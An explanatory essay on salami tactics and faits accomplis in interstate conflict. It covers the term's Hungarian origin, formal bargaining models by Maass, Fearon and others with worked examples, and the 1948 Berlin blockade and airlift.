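# Salami tactics and faits accomplis: gaining ground in small steps without open threats

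## What are salami tactics and faits accomplis?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one party takes without the other's consent, hoping the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. Salami tactics are repeated faits accomplis, each too small to provoke serious retaliation, that add up to a large gain. Scholars of international conflict use both terms mostly for territory, but the gain can also be a right of passage, a patrol area or a share of political control. The challenger is the party that tries to change the existing situation, and the defender is the party that loses if the change lasts. These labels don't imply that either party has the better claim.

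Both methods are old, but for a long time theorists rarely studied them in their own right. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) recalls returning to the classic books on coercion and bargaining for guidance when he was a strategist at the Pentagon. He found only casual references, in works about threats and crises.

### Force, threats and snatching

Dan Altman, a political scientist who has counted how often states gain land by each method, illustrates the difference with a robber who wants a wallet. If the robber knocks the owner down and takes it, he uses brute force, imposing the outcome by disabling his opponent. If he demands it at gunpoint, he uses coercion, because the owner hands it over for fear of what will happen if he refuses. If he snatches it and runs, he carries out a fait accompli.

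The methods differ in the choice they leave the owner. Brute force leaves him none. Under coercion, he decides whether to hand over the wallet, and the robber gets nothing until he does. If a thief snatches the wallet, the owner can only decide afterward whether to give chase, which may be dangerous. The thief doesn't have to be stronger than the owner. He needs a wallet within reach and an owner who thinks its contents aren't worth a chase, so the gain has to be limited.

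Threats come in two kinds. In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1966) used "deterrence" for preventing an act by making the other side fear the consequences, and "compellence" for a threat meant to make the other side do something. The deterring side announces a commitment, or lays a minefield, and waits. Compellence is harder because the threatening side has to move first, set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. For example, a car parked across a road deters other drivers from passing, but a driver who wants to make the parked car move has to approach so fast that only the other driver can prevent a crash. Schelling noted that "coercion" can cover both kinds, but when contrasted with the fait accompli, it means compellence.

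In a fait accompli, the challenger demands nothing, so it needs no compellent threat. It acts where the defender's deterrent threat does not clearly apply or where the defender would rather not carry it out. To reverse the gain by threat, the defender must then make a compellent one, which is the harder kind. The political scientist Richard Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, borrows Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's point that the former defender becomes the potential challenger and has to start any further confrontation.

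A red line is a stated limit that should bring a response if crossed. Few such limits are exact. Schelling pointed out that no country is likely to start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. A commitment does not operate below some threshold, and the threshold is usually unclear. Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island under Chinese Nationalist control, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). A gray area is an act or place that a red line does not clearly cover.

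Gray areas encourage challengers to probe, which means committing a small, deniable trespass to learn whether the defender will enforce a commitment. For example, a challenger might fly an aircraft over a border. If the defender reacts, the challenger calls the flight an accident, and nobody has to back down in public. If the defender lets it pass, the challenger flies again, a little further in, and the trespass becomes a precedent. Challengers use probes to gain information rather than to take possession, as they do with a fait accompli, but the same flight can serve both purposes because an uncontested probe is already a small gain.

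### From Budapest to the water's edge

The term "salami tactics" comes from Hungary. On 29 February 1952 Mátyás Rákosi, the head of the ruling Communist party, told a party indoctrination course how the Communists had taken power. In the election of November 1945 they had won 17 per cent of the vote and the Smallholders' Party 56, but the Communists still demanded the interior ministry and got it. In March 1946, after more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in Budapest, the Smallholders gave in to a demand to expel 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, then arrests over an alleged conspiracy, until the Smallholder prime minister resigned while abroad and his party began to break up. In the English text of the address, Rákosi (1952), *How we took over Hungary*, he sums up: "This work we called 'Salami Tactics'".

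The sausage in that address is the rival party, and its members are the slices. Rákosi also described, without the metaphor, the Communists' habit of starting with modest demands, so that opponents had no reason to mobilise, and raising them later. They first asked only for government control of the banks and later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. They took over industry in four or five phases over several years. TIME's April 1952 report *Salami Tactics* combined the two ideas and attributed to Rákosi a definition of the tactic as demanding a little more each day, "thin slice after thin slice". Strategists adopted this broader sense of a growing series of small encroachments.

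It is doubtful that Rákosi coined the phrase. Maass traces it to him, and to the late 1940s at the latest. But *Salami and Reparations*, a hostile account of Communist rule in Hungary, quotes another English translation of the speech, in which Rákosi says only that "in those days this was called 'salami tactics'", without saying who called it that. The historian Norman Stone thought the phrase might have come from Zoltán Pfeiffer, an anti-communist opponent whose party the government dissolved in 1947.

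Historians also disagree about whether the Communist takeovers in eastern Europe followed a step-by-step plan. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from his book *Dark Continent*, suggests that commentators read the plan into events afterwards. On his account, the takeovers looked alike in retrospect but were muddled and opportunistic at the time. Rákosi, a victor lecturing party students, had reason to make his success look more planned than it was, though he may still have had a plan. A series of small gains can look like a deliberate campaign whether or not anyone designed one.

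Schelling brought the phrase "salami tactics" into Cold War strategy, using the example of a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and dips his feet, since that hardly counts as being "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, pointing out that he is no wetter than before. Then he walks about at that depth, and later drifts a little deeper, arguing that it evens out because he keeps coming back. Before long his parents are shouting at him to stay within sight.

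No single step is serious enough for the parents to make a scene, and for each one the child has an argument that is nearly true. The order was weak because it never defined what counts as being in the water, and each position the parents tolerated became the baseline for judging the next. Schelling argued that states can do the same wherever no sharp line separates a minor transgression from a major affront, by starting with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and gradually increasing it. The comparison is limited because a parent can easily lift the child out, whereas a state that wants its territory back may have to fight for it. Schelling also noted that the tactic does not always work. He suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would stay below the American threshold for response.

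### One act or a series

A fait accompli can be over in a day. In 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a largely British- and French-owned company had run until then. Jackson distinguishes gradual faits accomplis from decisive ones, and coercive from non-coercive ones. Suez was decisive because Nasser took control all at once, and non-coercive because he did not use threats to get it. It was also risky, since it was followed by an Israeli invasion that Nasser probably did not intend to trigger.

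Salami tactics gain ground gradually. Jackson's standard example is North Korea's history of small-scale violence. North Korea keeps each incident below what it judges to be the level at which South Korea and the United States would retaliate, and together the incidents erode the credibility of the two countries' alliance.

A fait accompli can also come with an open threat. In 1945, by Schelling's account, French forces occupied a province in northern Italy that France intended to annex, and announced that they would treat any effort to dislodge them as a hostile act. Rather than try to dislodge them, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army, which depended entirely on American supplies, would get no more until it withdrew, and the French withdrew. The occupation was still a fait accompli, and not coercion in the robber's sense, because France used the threat to protect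 a gain it had already made.

Maass names four features that such acts must have to count as salami tactics. One is an enduring rivalry, in which each side treats the other's gain as its own loss. Rivalry gives weight to acts that would otherwise look trivial, so Maass excludes isolated episodes. He counts China's reabsorption of Hong Kong and Armenia's pursuit of Nagorno-Karabakh among these, though the second is an odd choice given how long Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over the territory. Another feature is the fait accompli. The challenger extends a patrol route, builds a fortification or occupies some land, and the rival must either accept the change or try to undo it. A third is limited scope. The challenger picks a loss that the rival will resent but not find worth reversing, and Maass works out this trade-off in a formal model.

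Maass's remaining feature is possible repetition. He defines salami tactics as the *repeated* use of limited faits accomplis but requires only the prospect of more, because he regards the tactic as a policy and not as an outcome. A challenger that takes one slice and then meets resistance has still used it. The challenger doesn't need a plan either, since an early success may suggest the next attempt. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to explain why challengers act, but it is awkward for the defender, who sees one small loss after the first slice and cannot tell whether the challenger will try to take more. The clear cases are therefore the ones with several slices. Suez does not qualify, because the government nationalised the whole canal at once and had no more of it to take.

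### What "without open coercion" means

In a fait accompli, the challenger takes what it wants instead of demanding it under threat, leaving the other side to make the next move or stand down. Jackson quotes Oran Young's description of this as "the initiative that forces the opponent to initiate".

Faits accomplis can still involve force. Soldiers carry out many of them, and the North Korean incidents were violent. Even when nobody fires a shot, the challenger's forces often give the defender a reason not to reverse the act. Maass expects challengers to fortify what they have taken, threaten counter-retaliation and publicly stress the dangers of escalation. The challenger, whom the defender had been trying to deter, then deters the defender, sometimes without saying anything because its troops are in plain view.

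Rákosi's Hungary fits the phrase badly. His party made its demands in the open, and he credited the "threatening effect" of the crowd for the expulsions of March 1946. As TIME remarked, he insisted on full control of the state security police from the start, and he would not share it with his coalition partners. He said that no open armed revolt was possible with Soviet troops in the country. The case that gave salami tactics their name was therefore in good part gradual coercion, and it resembles Schelling's example of the child in being gradual.

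### Why not "gray zone" or "hybrid warfare"?

Two newer terms cover some of the same events. In hybrid warfare, states or other armed groups combine conventional and irregular military operations, using a wide range of means. Gray-zone conflict is the attempt to change the existing order by unconventional means, somewhere between peace and war. The literature describes Russia's annexation of Crimea as a fait accompli, a step in salami tactics and a gray-zone problem.

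The newer terms cover much more than taking things in small steps. *Gray Is the New Black*, which offers a framework for countering gray-zone conflicts, counts cyber attacks, proxies and information operations among the methods. A disinformation campaign may do real damage without giving the challenger anything that the defender must decide whether to take back, and then the logic of the wallet does not apply. Maass grants that both terms usefully highlight how often present-day aggressors stop short of war, but finds them too broad for precise advice. Jackson (2017), in *Tactics of Strategic Competition*, doubts that "gray zone" describes anything new. Stoker and Whiteside (2020), in *Blurred Lines*, argue that the two terms do more harm than good because they distort the concepts of war and peace on which American strategy rests. Even a reader who finds that verdict too severe may want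 narrower terms for a narrower question. A gray zone, which is a whole style of conflict, also differs from a gray area, which is a spot that one particular red line does not cover, such as Quemoy in the 1950s.

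## Why would a defender accept a series of small losses?

In a fait accompli, the challenger moves first and leaves the defender to decide whether to start a fight. This explains much of the defender's restraint. The rest depends on what it would lose by fighting back, whether fighting back would work, and what it expects the challenger to take next.

### Who has to start the fight

In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling borrows the "last clear chance" doctrine from accident law. Before a collision, there is often a time when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. Schelling argues that in strategy, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges the situation to suit itself and leaves its opponent the last chance to stop. His oldest example is Xenophon, who drew up his Greeks with an impassable ravine behind them.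 They could not retreat, so the enemy alone decided whether there would be a battle.

A defender behind a guarded border has the same advantage, because a challenger who wants a hill on the other side has to start the shooting. Once the challenger's troops have slipped across and dug in, the defender has to start it to get the hill back. The burden of escalation has moved to the defender, though the hill and the armies are the same. Nikita Khrushchev made this point in 1959 when he warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman against sending tanks to hold Berlin. He said the Americans could have war if they wanted it, "but remember it will be your war".

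The burden of responding is heavy only if a fight would do the defender serious harm. A defender who can get a stray patrol to leave with a phone call hardly notices that burden.

### Maass's model

Maass puts these considerations into a two-stage model in an appendix to *Salami Tactics*. The challenger first decides whether to take a slice. If it does, the defender decides whether to accept the loss or retaliate, which can mean war, sanctions or some other punishment. S is the challenging state and R is its rival, the defender. The numbers in the last column are invented for the example below.

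| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QS, QR | value of the existing situation to the challenger and to the defender | cancels out |
| i | influence that the slice transfers from defender to challenger | varies |
| c | challenger's cost of taking the slice | 3 |
| xS | further gains the challenger expects later | 1 |
| xR | further losses the defender expects later | 3 |
| r | defender's cost of retaliating | 4 |
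| v | probability that retaliation reverses the slice | 0.5 |
| u | punishment that retaliation inflicts on the challenger | not needed |
| p | probability that the defender accepts | 1 |

The second stage comes first in the working, because the challenger has to anticipate it. A defender who accepts ends up with QR − i − xR. A defender who retaliates pays r, and still suffers both losses if the retaliation fails, which leaves it with QR − r − (1 − v)(i + xR). It accepts when

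QR − i − xR > QR − r − (1 − v)(i + xR).

QR cancels, and collecting the loss terms on one side gives

r > v(i + xR).

So the defender accepts when retaliating costs more than the losses it can be expected to prevent.

The challenger keeps QS if it does nothing. If it takes the slice and the defender accepts, it has QS − c + i + xS. If the defender retaliates, it has QS − c − u + (1 − v)(i + xS). Weighting these two outcomes by p and 1 − p, the challenger acts when

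(1 − v(1 − p))(i + xS) > c + (1 − p)u.

When it is sure of acceptance, p equals 1 and the condition shrinks to

i + xS > c.

The slice therefore has to be larger than c − xS to be worth taking, and smaller than r/v − xR to go unanswered. There is room between the two limits when

r > v(c + xR − xS).

Maass infers from this combined condition that circumstances favor salami tactics when retaliation would be a heavy burden, reversal is unlikely, the act itself requires little, the defender has little fear of further losses, and the challenger strongly hopes for further gains.

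The combined condition no longer includes i, the size of the slice, so a particular seizure may still be too big even when the condition holds. The condition suggests that some size would work but doesn't guarantee it. If the challenger's hopes are very high, the condition can hold while r/v − xR is below zero, and the defender would then resist even the smallest slice.

### Twenty in five slices

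With the numbers in the table, the lower limit is 3 − 1 = 2 and the upper limit is 4/0.5 − 3 = 5. Any slice between 2 and 5 is worth taking, and the defender does not respond to it.

Now suppose the whole disputed area is worth 20. If the challenger takes it all at once, the defender loses 4 by retaliating but saves 0.5 × 20 = 10 on average, even with no further losses to fear, so it resists. If the challenger takes a slice worth 4 instead, the defender still loses 4 by retaliating but saves only 0.5 × (4 + 3) = 3.5 on average, so it lets the slice go. The same comparison applies to each later slice except the last, when the defender has no further losses to fear and so even less reason to retaliate. After five slices, the challenger has spent 15 and holds the whole area.

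The defender's mistake is to underestimate xR. When it gave up the first slice, it feared losing another 3 but went on to lose another 16. A defender who expects at the first slice to lose all 20 resists, because the expected saving of 10 exceeds the cost of 4. On these numbers the challenger then has no reason to try, since half of (4 + 1), or 2.5, is less than the 3 that the attempt costs, even before any punishment.

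Foresight also helps less the later it comes. A defender who recognizes the pattern after three slices has 8 left to lose. Resisting would save 4 on average but also bring losses of 4, so the defender would no longer gain anything by it.

Foresight helps only if resisting now would stop the later slices. Maass assumes that it would, because in his model a successful reversal removes the later losses, xR, as well as the current one, i. Suppose instead that the defender wins back the slice and the challenger returns the following year. The later losses then cancel out of the comparison because they happen whatever the defender does, and the defender accepts whenever r > vi. For a slice of 4, r is 4 and vi is 2, so the defender lets the first slice go even though it knows it will lose everything.

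Between the two extremes, a successful reversal might prevent some of the later losses. With 16 still to come, resisting the first slice is worthwhile if success would prevent more than a quarter of them. People who argue for stopping a challenger at the first slice usually rely on an estimate of that share, which is often harder to defend than the prediction that more slices are coming.

Maass also describes a challenger who acts despite expecting retaliation. With p at zero, the condition is (1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u, which holds if reversal is unlikely and the gain exceeds the cost and the punishment combined. He uses this to explain why Russia acted in Ukraine in 2014, when sanctions were nearly certain. This accounts for Russia's decision but does not fully explain why Western governments imposed the sanctions. In the model, punishment itself does not benefit the defender, so a defender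 with one chance in twenty of reversing the loss retaliates only if that costs less than a twentieth of what is at stake. Either the sanctions cost Western governments little relative to what they feared losing next, or they served a purpose that the model leaves out, such as warning others.

### Spain in Florida

Maass's main historical case is the American annexation of Florida from Spain in the 1810s. The United States took the territory in slices, with little effort. In 1810 President James Madison sent a single agent to encourage an uprising in West Florida. Rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the area. In 1812 another agent, George Mathews, took the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island with 70 Georgians and nine Floridians. Madison disavowed him, but told the governor of Georgia not to make Mathews's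 men surrender the territory to Spain. By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had captured every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St. Augustine, and President James Monroe's government said he had exceeded his orders.

Spain could hardly consider retaliating. Rebellions were breaking up its empire in the Americas, the European powers refused to help, and it might have lost the rest of the empire in a war with the United States. It also could not spare the troops to hold Florida. In 1819 it ceded the territory, and its main demand in return was a fixed border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Six years later, John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that border for the United States, instructed his envoy to newly independent Mexico to ask about moving it.

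Maass chose this case because it fits his model closely, so it illustrates the five conditions without testing them. Spanish leaders thought American conduct "Machiavellian" and asked for protection against further encroachment in return for Florida, so the small steps had not lulled them. Retaliation would have required so much of Spain, and was so unlikely to work, that Spain would probably have given way even with perfect foresight.

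### Why the challenger does not ask first

A seizure takes resources and risks a fight. If both sides can see roughly how it would end, they should prefer to agree on a transfer instead. According to War on the Rocks, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar argued in 2016 that the military fait accompli stems from a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to a promise that would leave both sides better off. Two features of a seizure can prevent such a deal.

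The first is uncertainty about how much the challenger would lose by seizing ground. Suppose two sides could divide a piece of ground worth 10, and the defender would not fight to get it back. The challenger would lose either 1 or 6 in seizing it, for a net gain of 9 or 4, and only the challenger knows which. The defender puts the probability of the lower figure at one in five. To be sure of preventing a seizure, it has to offer 9, and so lose 9. If it offers 4, only the challenger that would lose 6 accepts, and the defender's average loss is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2. It therefore offers 4 and accepts a one in five chance that the challenger will seize all the ground. A challenger that would lose only 1 can't get a better offer by saying so, because one that would lose 6 would say the same.

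Surprise is the other obstacle to a negotiated settlement. A lightly guarded island may be easy to take, but a challenger who opens negotiations alerts the defender, who sends a garrison and removes that advantage. The two could in principle agree on terms that reflect how exposed the island is, but the defender would have to believe that the challenger won't strike during the talks, and the challenger would have to believe that the defender won't use them to reinforce. Neither promise is very credible. This may be part of why, as Altman's counts show, states so rarely gain land by threat.

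### Land that makes the next slice easier

In Maass's model, each side has an estimate of what will come later. In an older model, from Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), the later slices follow from the situation itself. Two states divide a territory, and land is also a source of military strength. In each round the challenger moves the border, and the defender either accepts the change or goes to war. War permanently eliminates one of them. Each side's odds of winning depend on how much land it held in the *previous* round, because the challenger has had no time to turn its latest gain into strength. If the defender accepts, the challenger starts the next round stronger.

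Both sides know all this and can work out how the game will continue. Fearon proves that the defender still doesn't fight at the start, even though its chances are best then, and that there is no war along the only path on which both sides' threats are credible.

Take his simplest case, in which a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Let k be the defender's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one. By accepting a slice of size s, the defender postpones the cost of war by one round, which is worth k(1 − δ). It also loses s in this round and every later one, which is worth s/(1 − δ). The challenger takes exactly enough to make the two equal:

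s = k(1 − δ)².

If the defender's losses from war equal what the whole territory yields in one round, and δ is 0.9, the challenger takes 1 per cent of the territory each round. If the defender is more patient and δ is 0.99, the challenger takes 0.01 per cent each round. In both cases the challenger keeps taking slices until the defender has nothing left.

Unlike the defender in the five-slice example, this one foresees everything, yet it still gives way. The discounted sum of all its losses is exactly k, the cost of one war, and the challenger spreads them so thinly over time that fighting is never the better choice. The defender's foresight does make the slices smaller. If land had no effect on strength, the challenger would take k(1 − δ) at once, or 10 per cent in the first example, and then stop. Because land does affect strength, the challenger needs ten rounds to take that much, but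 it continues to take land afterwards.

Whether the concessions stop depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning. When a little more land makes victory much more likely, which Fearon calls offense dominance, the side that starts out weaker loses everything or nearly everything. When extra land makes little difference, which he calls defense dominance, the concessions lead to a stable border. A defender who gives up ground then loses strength more slowly than land, so it becomes more willing to fight for what remains. For example, if losing 10 per cent of the land reduces the defender's chance of winning by only five percentage points, and the other numbers are the same as for the patient defender above, the border settles with the challenger holding 52 per cent of the land.

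Conceding step by step is therefore a rational way to keep the peace in this model, but the proof assumes that the land can be divided as finely as the two sides like, that the odds of winning a war shift smoothly as the border moves, and that neither state seeks risk. The peace can break down if a slice can't be made small enough, or if one slice brings a sudden jump in strength. Fearon mentions rivers, mountains, border fortifications and the Golan Heights. Suppose the challenger would rather fight than accept the present border forever, and the smallest concession that would satisfy it includes the heights. Both sides would be better off than in a war if the challenger took the heights and kept a promise not to exploit them. But the challenger can't commit to that promise, so a defender who cares enough about the future fights now, while it still holds the high ground.

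Fearon concludes that salami tactics generally work, because nobody can credibly threaten war "over a small enough piece of salami". That conclusion depends heavily on his assumption that the defender can only accept the loss or fight to the finish. A defender who could push the border back a mile with modest losses would have a more credible response to a small advance, and Maass's model allows for this possibility.

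### When acceptance reveals weakness

In Fearon's model, neither side has private information. In practice, a defender who accepts a loss also reveals something about how much it will tolerate. Gieczewski (2023), in the preliminary draft *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, examines whether the challenger should then demand more, as one might expect. In each round of the model, the challenger makes a demand. The defender can accept it, which continues the relationship for another round, or end the relationship for good, for instance by going to war. Only the defender knows how much it would lose by ending the relationship, and that amount is fixed.

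Gieczewski explains that the economist Jean Tirole showed in 2016 that the demand never rises in the basic version. Suppose the defender's loss from a break could be anything from just above 0 to 10, all equally likely. Half of all defenders would accept a demand of 5, which gives the challenger its highest possible expected gain, 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the defender accepts, the challenger learns that the defender's loss from a break is between 5 and 10. If the challenger then raised the demand to 6, a fifth of the remaining possible defenders would refuse, and its expected gain would be 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, less than the certain 5. The challenger had already allowed for refusals when it chose the first demand, so acceptance gives it no new reason to demand more.

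Gieczewski then adds to each round some passing circumstance, such as a bad week in domestic politics, that makes acceptance slightly easier or harder for the defender. The challenger can't see it before making its demand. A slight increase in the demand now causes a break only if the defender was already near its limit and the week is also bad. Halving the increase halves the challenger's gain but cuts the risk of a break to roughly a quarter, so a small enough step is always worth taking. The same reasoning applies in the next round. Demands rise gradually, sometimes with a sudden jump, until the defender breaks off.

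The result is clearest for a defender who considers only the current round. If the defender looks ahead and the challenger can commit itself to a schedule of demands, the break still comes eventually, provided the defender is less patient than the challenger. Without such commitment, the defender may treat any unexpected increase in demands as a sign of much harsher ones to come and leave at once, and fear of that can hold the challenger back. This works less well when the defender can't tell clearly whether the challenger has departed from the usual pattern, as happens with deniable probes.

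In Fearon's model, the defender gets weaker with each loss, and if the odds of winning a war depend heavily on land, it can be eliminated without ever fighting. In Gieczewski's model, the defender stays as strong as it was at the start, and it eventually fights. A long record of tolerance is therefore poor evidence that the next small step is safe, even though the challenger was right to take each of the earlier ones.

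### Several defenders

Rákosi's rivals were a coalition, and each remaining group could hope that the latest expulsion had nothing to do with it. Che, Huang and Lim (2026) model that hope in *First They Came for the Others*. An attacker may strike one victim and then another. Only the attacker knows its benefits from the two, b1 and b2, but everybody knows that the first victim is the more attractive target. Each attack costs c. The victims do better by fighting together than by surrendering, and better by surrendering than by fighting alone. The second victim sees whether the first resists before deciding whether to join in, so the two can't fail merely because each was waiting for the other.

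An attacker can take two victims in turn without resistance only because the second isn't sure it will be next. If it were sure, it would join the first victim's defense, and the first, expecting help, would fight. Instead, the second victim has to estimate how likely the attacker is to want it too, given that the attacker thought the first victim worth attacking. If that probability is below (p2ℓ + d)/ℓ, the second victim stays out and the first surrenders. Here ℓ is the loss from being conquered, d is the loss from fighting itself, and p2 is the attacker's chance of beating both victims together.

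This leads to an odd result about the cost of attacking. Suppose ℓ is 10, d is 2 and p2 is 0.3, so that the threshold is one half, and let every combination of benefits between 0 and 1 that respects the ranking be equally likely. The probability that the second victim is next is then (1 − c)/(1 + c). If an attack costs 0.2, the probability is two thirds and the second victim joins. If an attack costs 0.6, it is a quarter, and staying out is reasonable. An expensive attack suggests that the attacker had some special reason to want this particular victim. A strong norm against aggression can therefore prevent many attacks and still make the ones that happen look like exceptions. (At the higher cost there is also an equilibrium in which the victims would resist together, so division is possible but not certain.)

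The bystander's estimate plays the same role here as xR in Maass's model, and attackers have good reason to keep the estimate low. Hitler, for example, presented his claim to the Sudetenland in 1938 as a limited grievance about ethnic Germans. The first victim, by contrast, tries to persuade the others that the attack is part of a larger campaign. Che and colleagues show that treaties can make the bystander more or less likely to help. A collective-defense pact makes staying out worse for the bystander, while a non-aggression pact with the attacker can reassure it and leave the first victim to face the attacker alone.

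## How did the two sides test each other over Berlin?

Between 1948 and 1963, the Soviet Union and the Western powers repeatedly looked for steps in Berlin that the other side could undo only by firing first, which neither wanted to do. Most of the Soviet attempts failed. The one large attempt that succeeded was the closing of the border inside the city in August 1961, on ground that the United States had never promised to defend.

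### A city inside the Soviet zone

After the Second World War, the four victors divided Germany into occupation zones and Berlin into sectors. The American, British and French sectors became West Berlin, and the Soviet sector became East Berlin. The whole city lay inside the Soviet zone, which later became East Germany. The city was about 100 miles from the West German border, with three highways, three air corridors, railways and waterways leading to it, according to *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* (Harrison, 1993), a study based on East German and Soviet archives.

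The Western powers' right to fly to Berlin was in writing. In November 1945 the four powers' joint council for Germany approved the air corridors, and officers from all four countries shared an air safety center in the city. The right to travel there by land was much vaguer. It rested mainly on what the Western commanders and the Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov had told one another at a June 1945 meeting, and on working arrangements that developed afterward. Harrington stresses in *Berlin on the Brink*, a history of the 1948 blockade, that the wartime allies set up the Western enclaves without well-defined access rights. When the Soviets closed the land routes, the United States cited "existing agreements" on freight and passenger traffic in its note of protest, which the United Nations circulated, but the Soviets could always dispute what those agreements were.

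Custom governed much of daily practice. The National Archives' *Convoys! Allied Access to Berlin* describes how military trains and truck convoys had to pass through guarded checkpoints, where fairly junior officers from both sides argued over procedure, such as whether soldiers had to climb down from their trucks so that a Soviet officer could count them. Inside the city, people crossed the sector boundary on foot, by streetcar or by subway. A 1971 article reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal's *Looking Back on a Divided City* (2019) calls the controls there "perfunctory".

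The Western garrisons couldn't have held the city against the Soviet forces around it. They were valuable because a Soviet attack was certain to kill American, British and French soldiers and so bring in their governments. The National Interest's *A Berlin Strategy* makes this point about the American brigade, whose presence signaled to Soviet leaders that the United States would fight. Such a force is called a tripwire. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, names West Berlin as the precedent for using tripwires against faits accomplis, though scholars dispute how well tripwires work. But the garrisons' soldiers and supplies had to cross Soviet-controlled territory, so the Soviets could put pressure on the garrisons without attacking them.

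### The trains stop

On 30 March 1948 the deputy Soviet commander told the Western powers that from midnight on 31 March all Allied traffic through the Soviet zone would have to submit to inspection. The Soviet army had been holding large exercises, but General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, and his superiors in Washington saw a political challenge to their presence in Berlin rather than a threat of war.

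Soviet soldiers who could board and search military trains could also decide which trains went through, though an inspection was hardly worth a war. Clay sent a train to see what would happen, with armed guards under orders to keep the Soviets off. By his later account, the Soviets switched it onto a siding, where it sat for a few days until it withdrew. They had no need to board it, and nobody fired a shot.

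On 2 April, Lovett (1948), the under secretary of state, reported that passenger trains had stopped and that no military freight was leaving the city. Road traffic, air traffic and civilian freight were normal. Clay believed he could carry on indefinitely with more aircraft for passengers, and he rejected any compromise because he thought it would help the Soviets. A State Department (1948) telegram of the same day predicted that trouble would eventually come on the last open highway, and that interference with flights would follow.

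Three days later a Soviet fighter collided with a British airliner approaching Berlin, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The collision may have been an accident during a close pass. The British and American commanders ordered fighter escorts for their transports, but dropped the order once the Soviet commander assured them that he intended no interference with flights. The dispute in the air ended differently from the one over the railway. The West had quickly shown that it would send armed aircraft into the corridors, and the Soviets had backed away.

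Some American officers wanted to send their families home that spring. According to *The Berlin Crisis 1948* (2023), a page on a history blog, Clay called it "unbecoming" for an officer to show nerves. He offered to transfer anyone who was uneasy, and said he didn't want anyone who had sent his family away to stay with him in Berlin. His own wife stayed throughout the airlift. Keeping civilians in the city made an American withdrawal look less likely, but it also put them at risk.

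### The blockade and the convoy

In June the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, as part of their move toward a West German state, and then extended it to their sectors of Berlin. The Soviets had agreed to neither step. *To Save a City*, an American history of the airlift, describes the currency reform as a pretext for Soviet action. It may have been a pretext for cutting off Berlin, but the Soviets also had a real grievance. The Western powers were settling the future of most of Germany without them, so each side could regard the other as the challenger.

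On 24 June the Soviets stopped road and rail traffic to West Berlin. They blamed "technical difficulties", including repairs to a highway bridge. The excuse was thin, but it spared them from openly claiming a right to starve two million people, and they could end the blockade whenever they liked by announcing that the repairs were complete.

According to an editors' note to a July telegram from Douglas (1948), the American ambassador in London, American officials expected the Soviets to use the blockade to force negotiations on Germany on terms favorable to Moscow. The officials regarded two possible Soviet aims as wholly unacceptable: a Western withdrawal from Berlin under pressure, and a halt to the measures already under way in the western zones.

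The Soviets blamed the blockade on technical difficulties. On 10 July, Clay (1948) proposed telling them that, if it continued, the Americans were ready to deal with those difficulties themselves. On a specified date they would send a convoy up the highway with its own bridging equipment. Clay was sure that it would reach Berlin. He argued that the Soviets did not want war but knew that the Allies did not want it either, and would therefore keep pressing until they thought hostilities might occur. In his view, the convoy would not start a war unless the Soviets already had a fixed plan for one, in which case leaving Berlin would only bring pressure elsewhere. The next day his political adviser, Robert Murphy, wrote that the United States would lose any rights it did not exercise, and that convoys were no riskier than remaining in the city.

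Clay's argument covered only two possibilities: the Soviets would let the convoy through, or they would fight. He admitted that once the convoy crossed the border, it was committed to reaching Berlin. But the Soviets had already stopped an armed train by throwing a railway switch. General Omar Bradley, the army chief of staff to whom Clay addressed the telegram, later pointed out that the Soviets could have halted a convoy without firing on it, for instance by blowing up one bridge ahead of it and another behind. The Americans, stuck in the Soviet zone, would then have had to choose between shooting and retreating.

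A course reading at Dickinson College says that President Truman and his secretary of state, George Marshall, preferred a policy that Marshall called "unprovocative" but "firm". The Washington Times (2013), in a review of Harrington's book, quotes Harrington making a similar point, that the West avoided convoys, ultimatums and corners. Some officials never accepted that choice. William Stearman, a diplomat, still thought ground forces could have broken the blockade when ADST, an oral history project, interviewed him in 1992. He may have been right, since the Soviets were cautious throughout, but a convoy would have tested their caution where they had the most ways to block it peacefully.

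The airlift left the Soviets to decide whether to use force. Western transports flew through corridors that the Soviets had agreed to in writing. The Soviets could stop a train by switching it onto a siding, but to stop the flights they would probably have had to shoot down unarmed aircraft. Soviet pilots flew close to the transports but did not shoot, and Soviet officers kept working in the shared air safety center. They may have held back partly because few people on either side expected planes to feed and heat a large city through the winter. By the end of the airlift, aircraft had delivered about 2.3 million tons of coal, food and other supplies.

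### Altman's reading of the blockade

In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, a thesis that relies heavily on declassified documents, Dan Altman (2015) treats a crisis as a search for gray areas and other weaknesses in the opponent's red lines, with each side taking as much as it can without openly firing on the other. He uses the blockade to challenge the usual account, in which the side that better convinces its opponent of its willingness to fight prevails. In *Advancing without Attacking*, Altman (2018) applies his account to pressure as well as to gains, and argues that it best explains the course of the blockade.

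The moves fit this reading well. The Soviets used a railway switch and a repair notice, and the West used transport planes. Either side could have stopped the other by shooting, but both chose not to. If the contest had mainly been about showing more resolve, Clay's convoy should have been the obvious move, yet Truman rejected it and the West still won.

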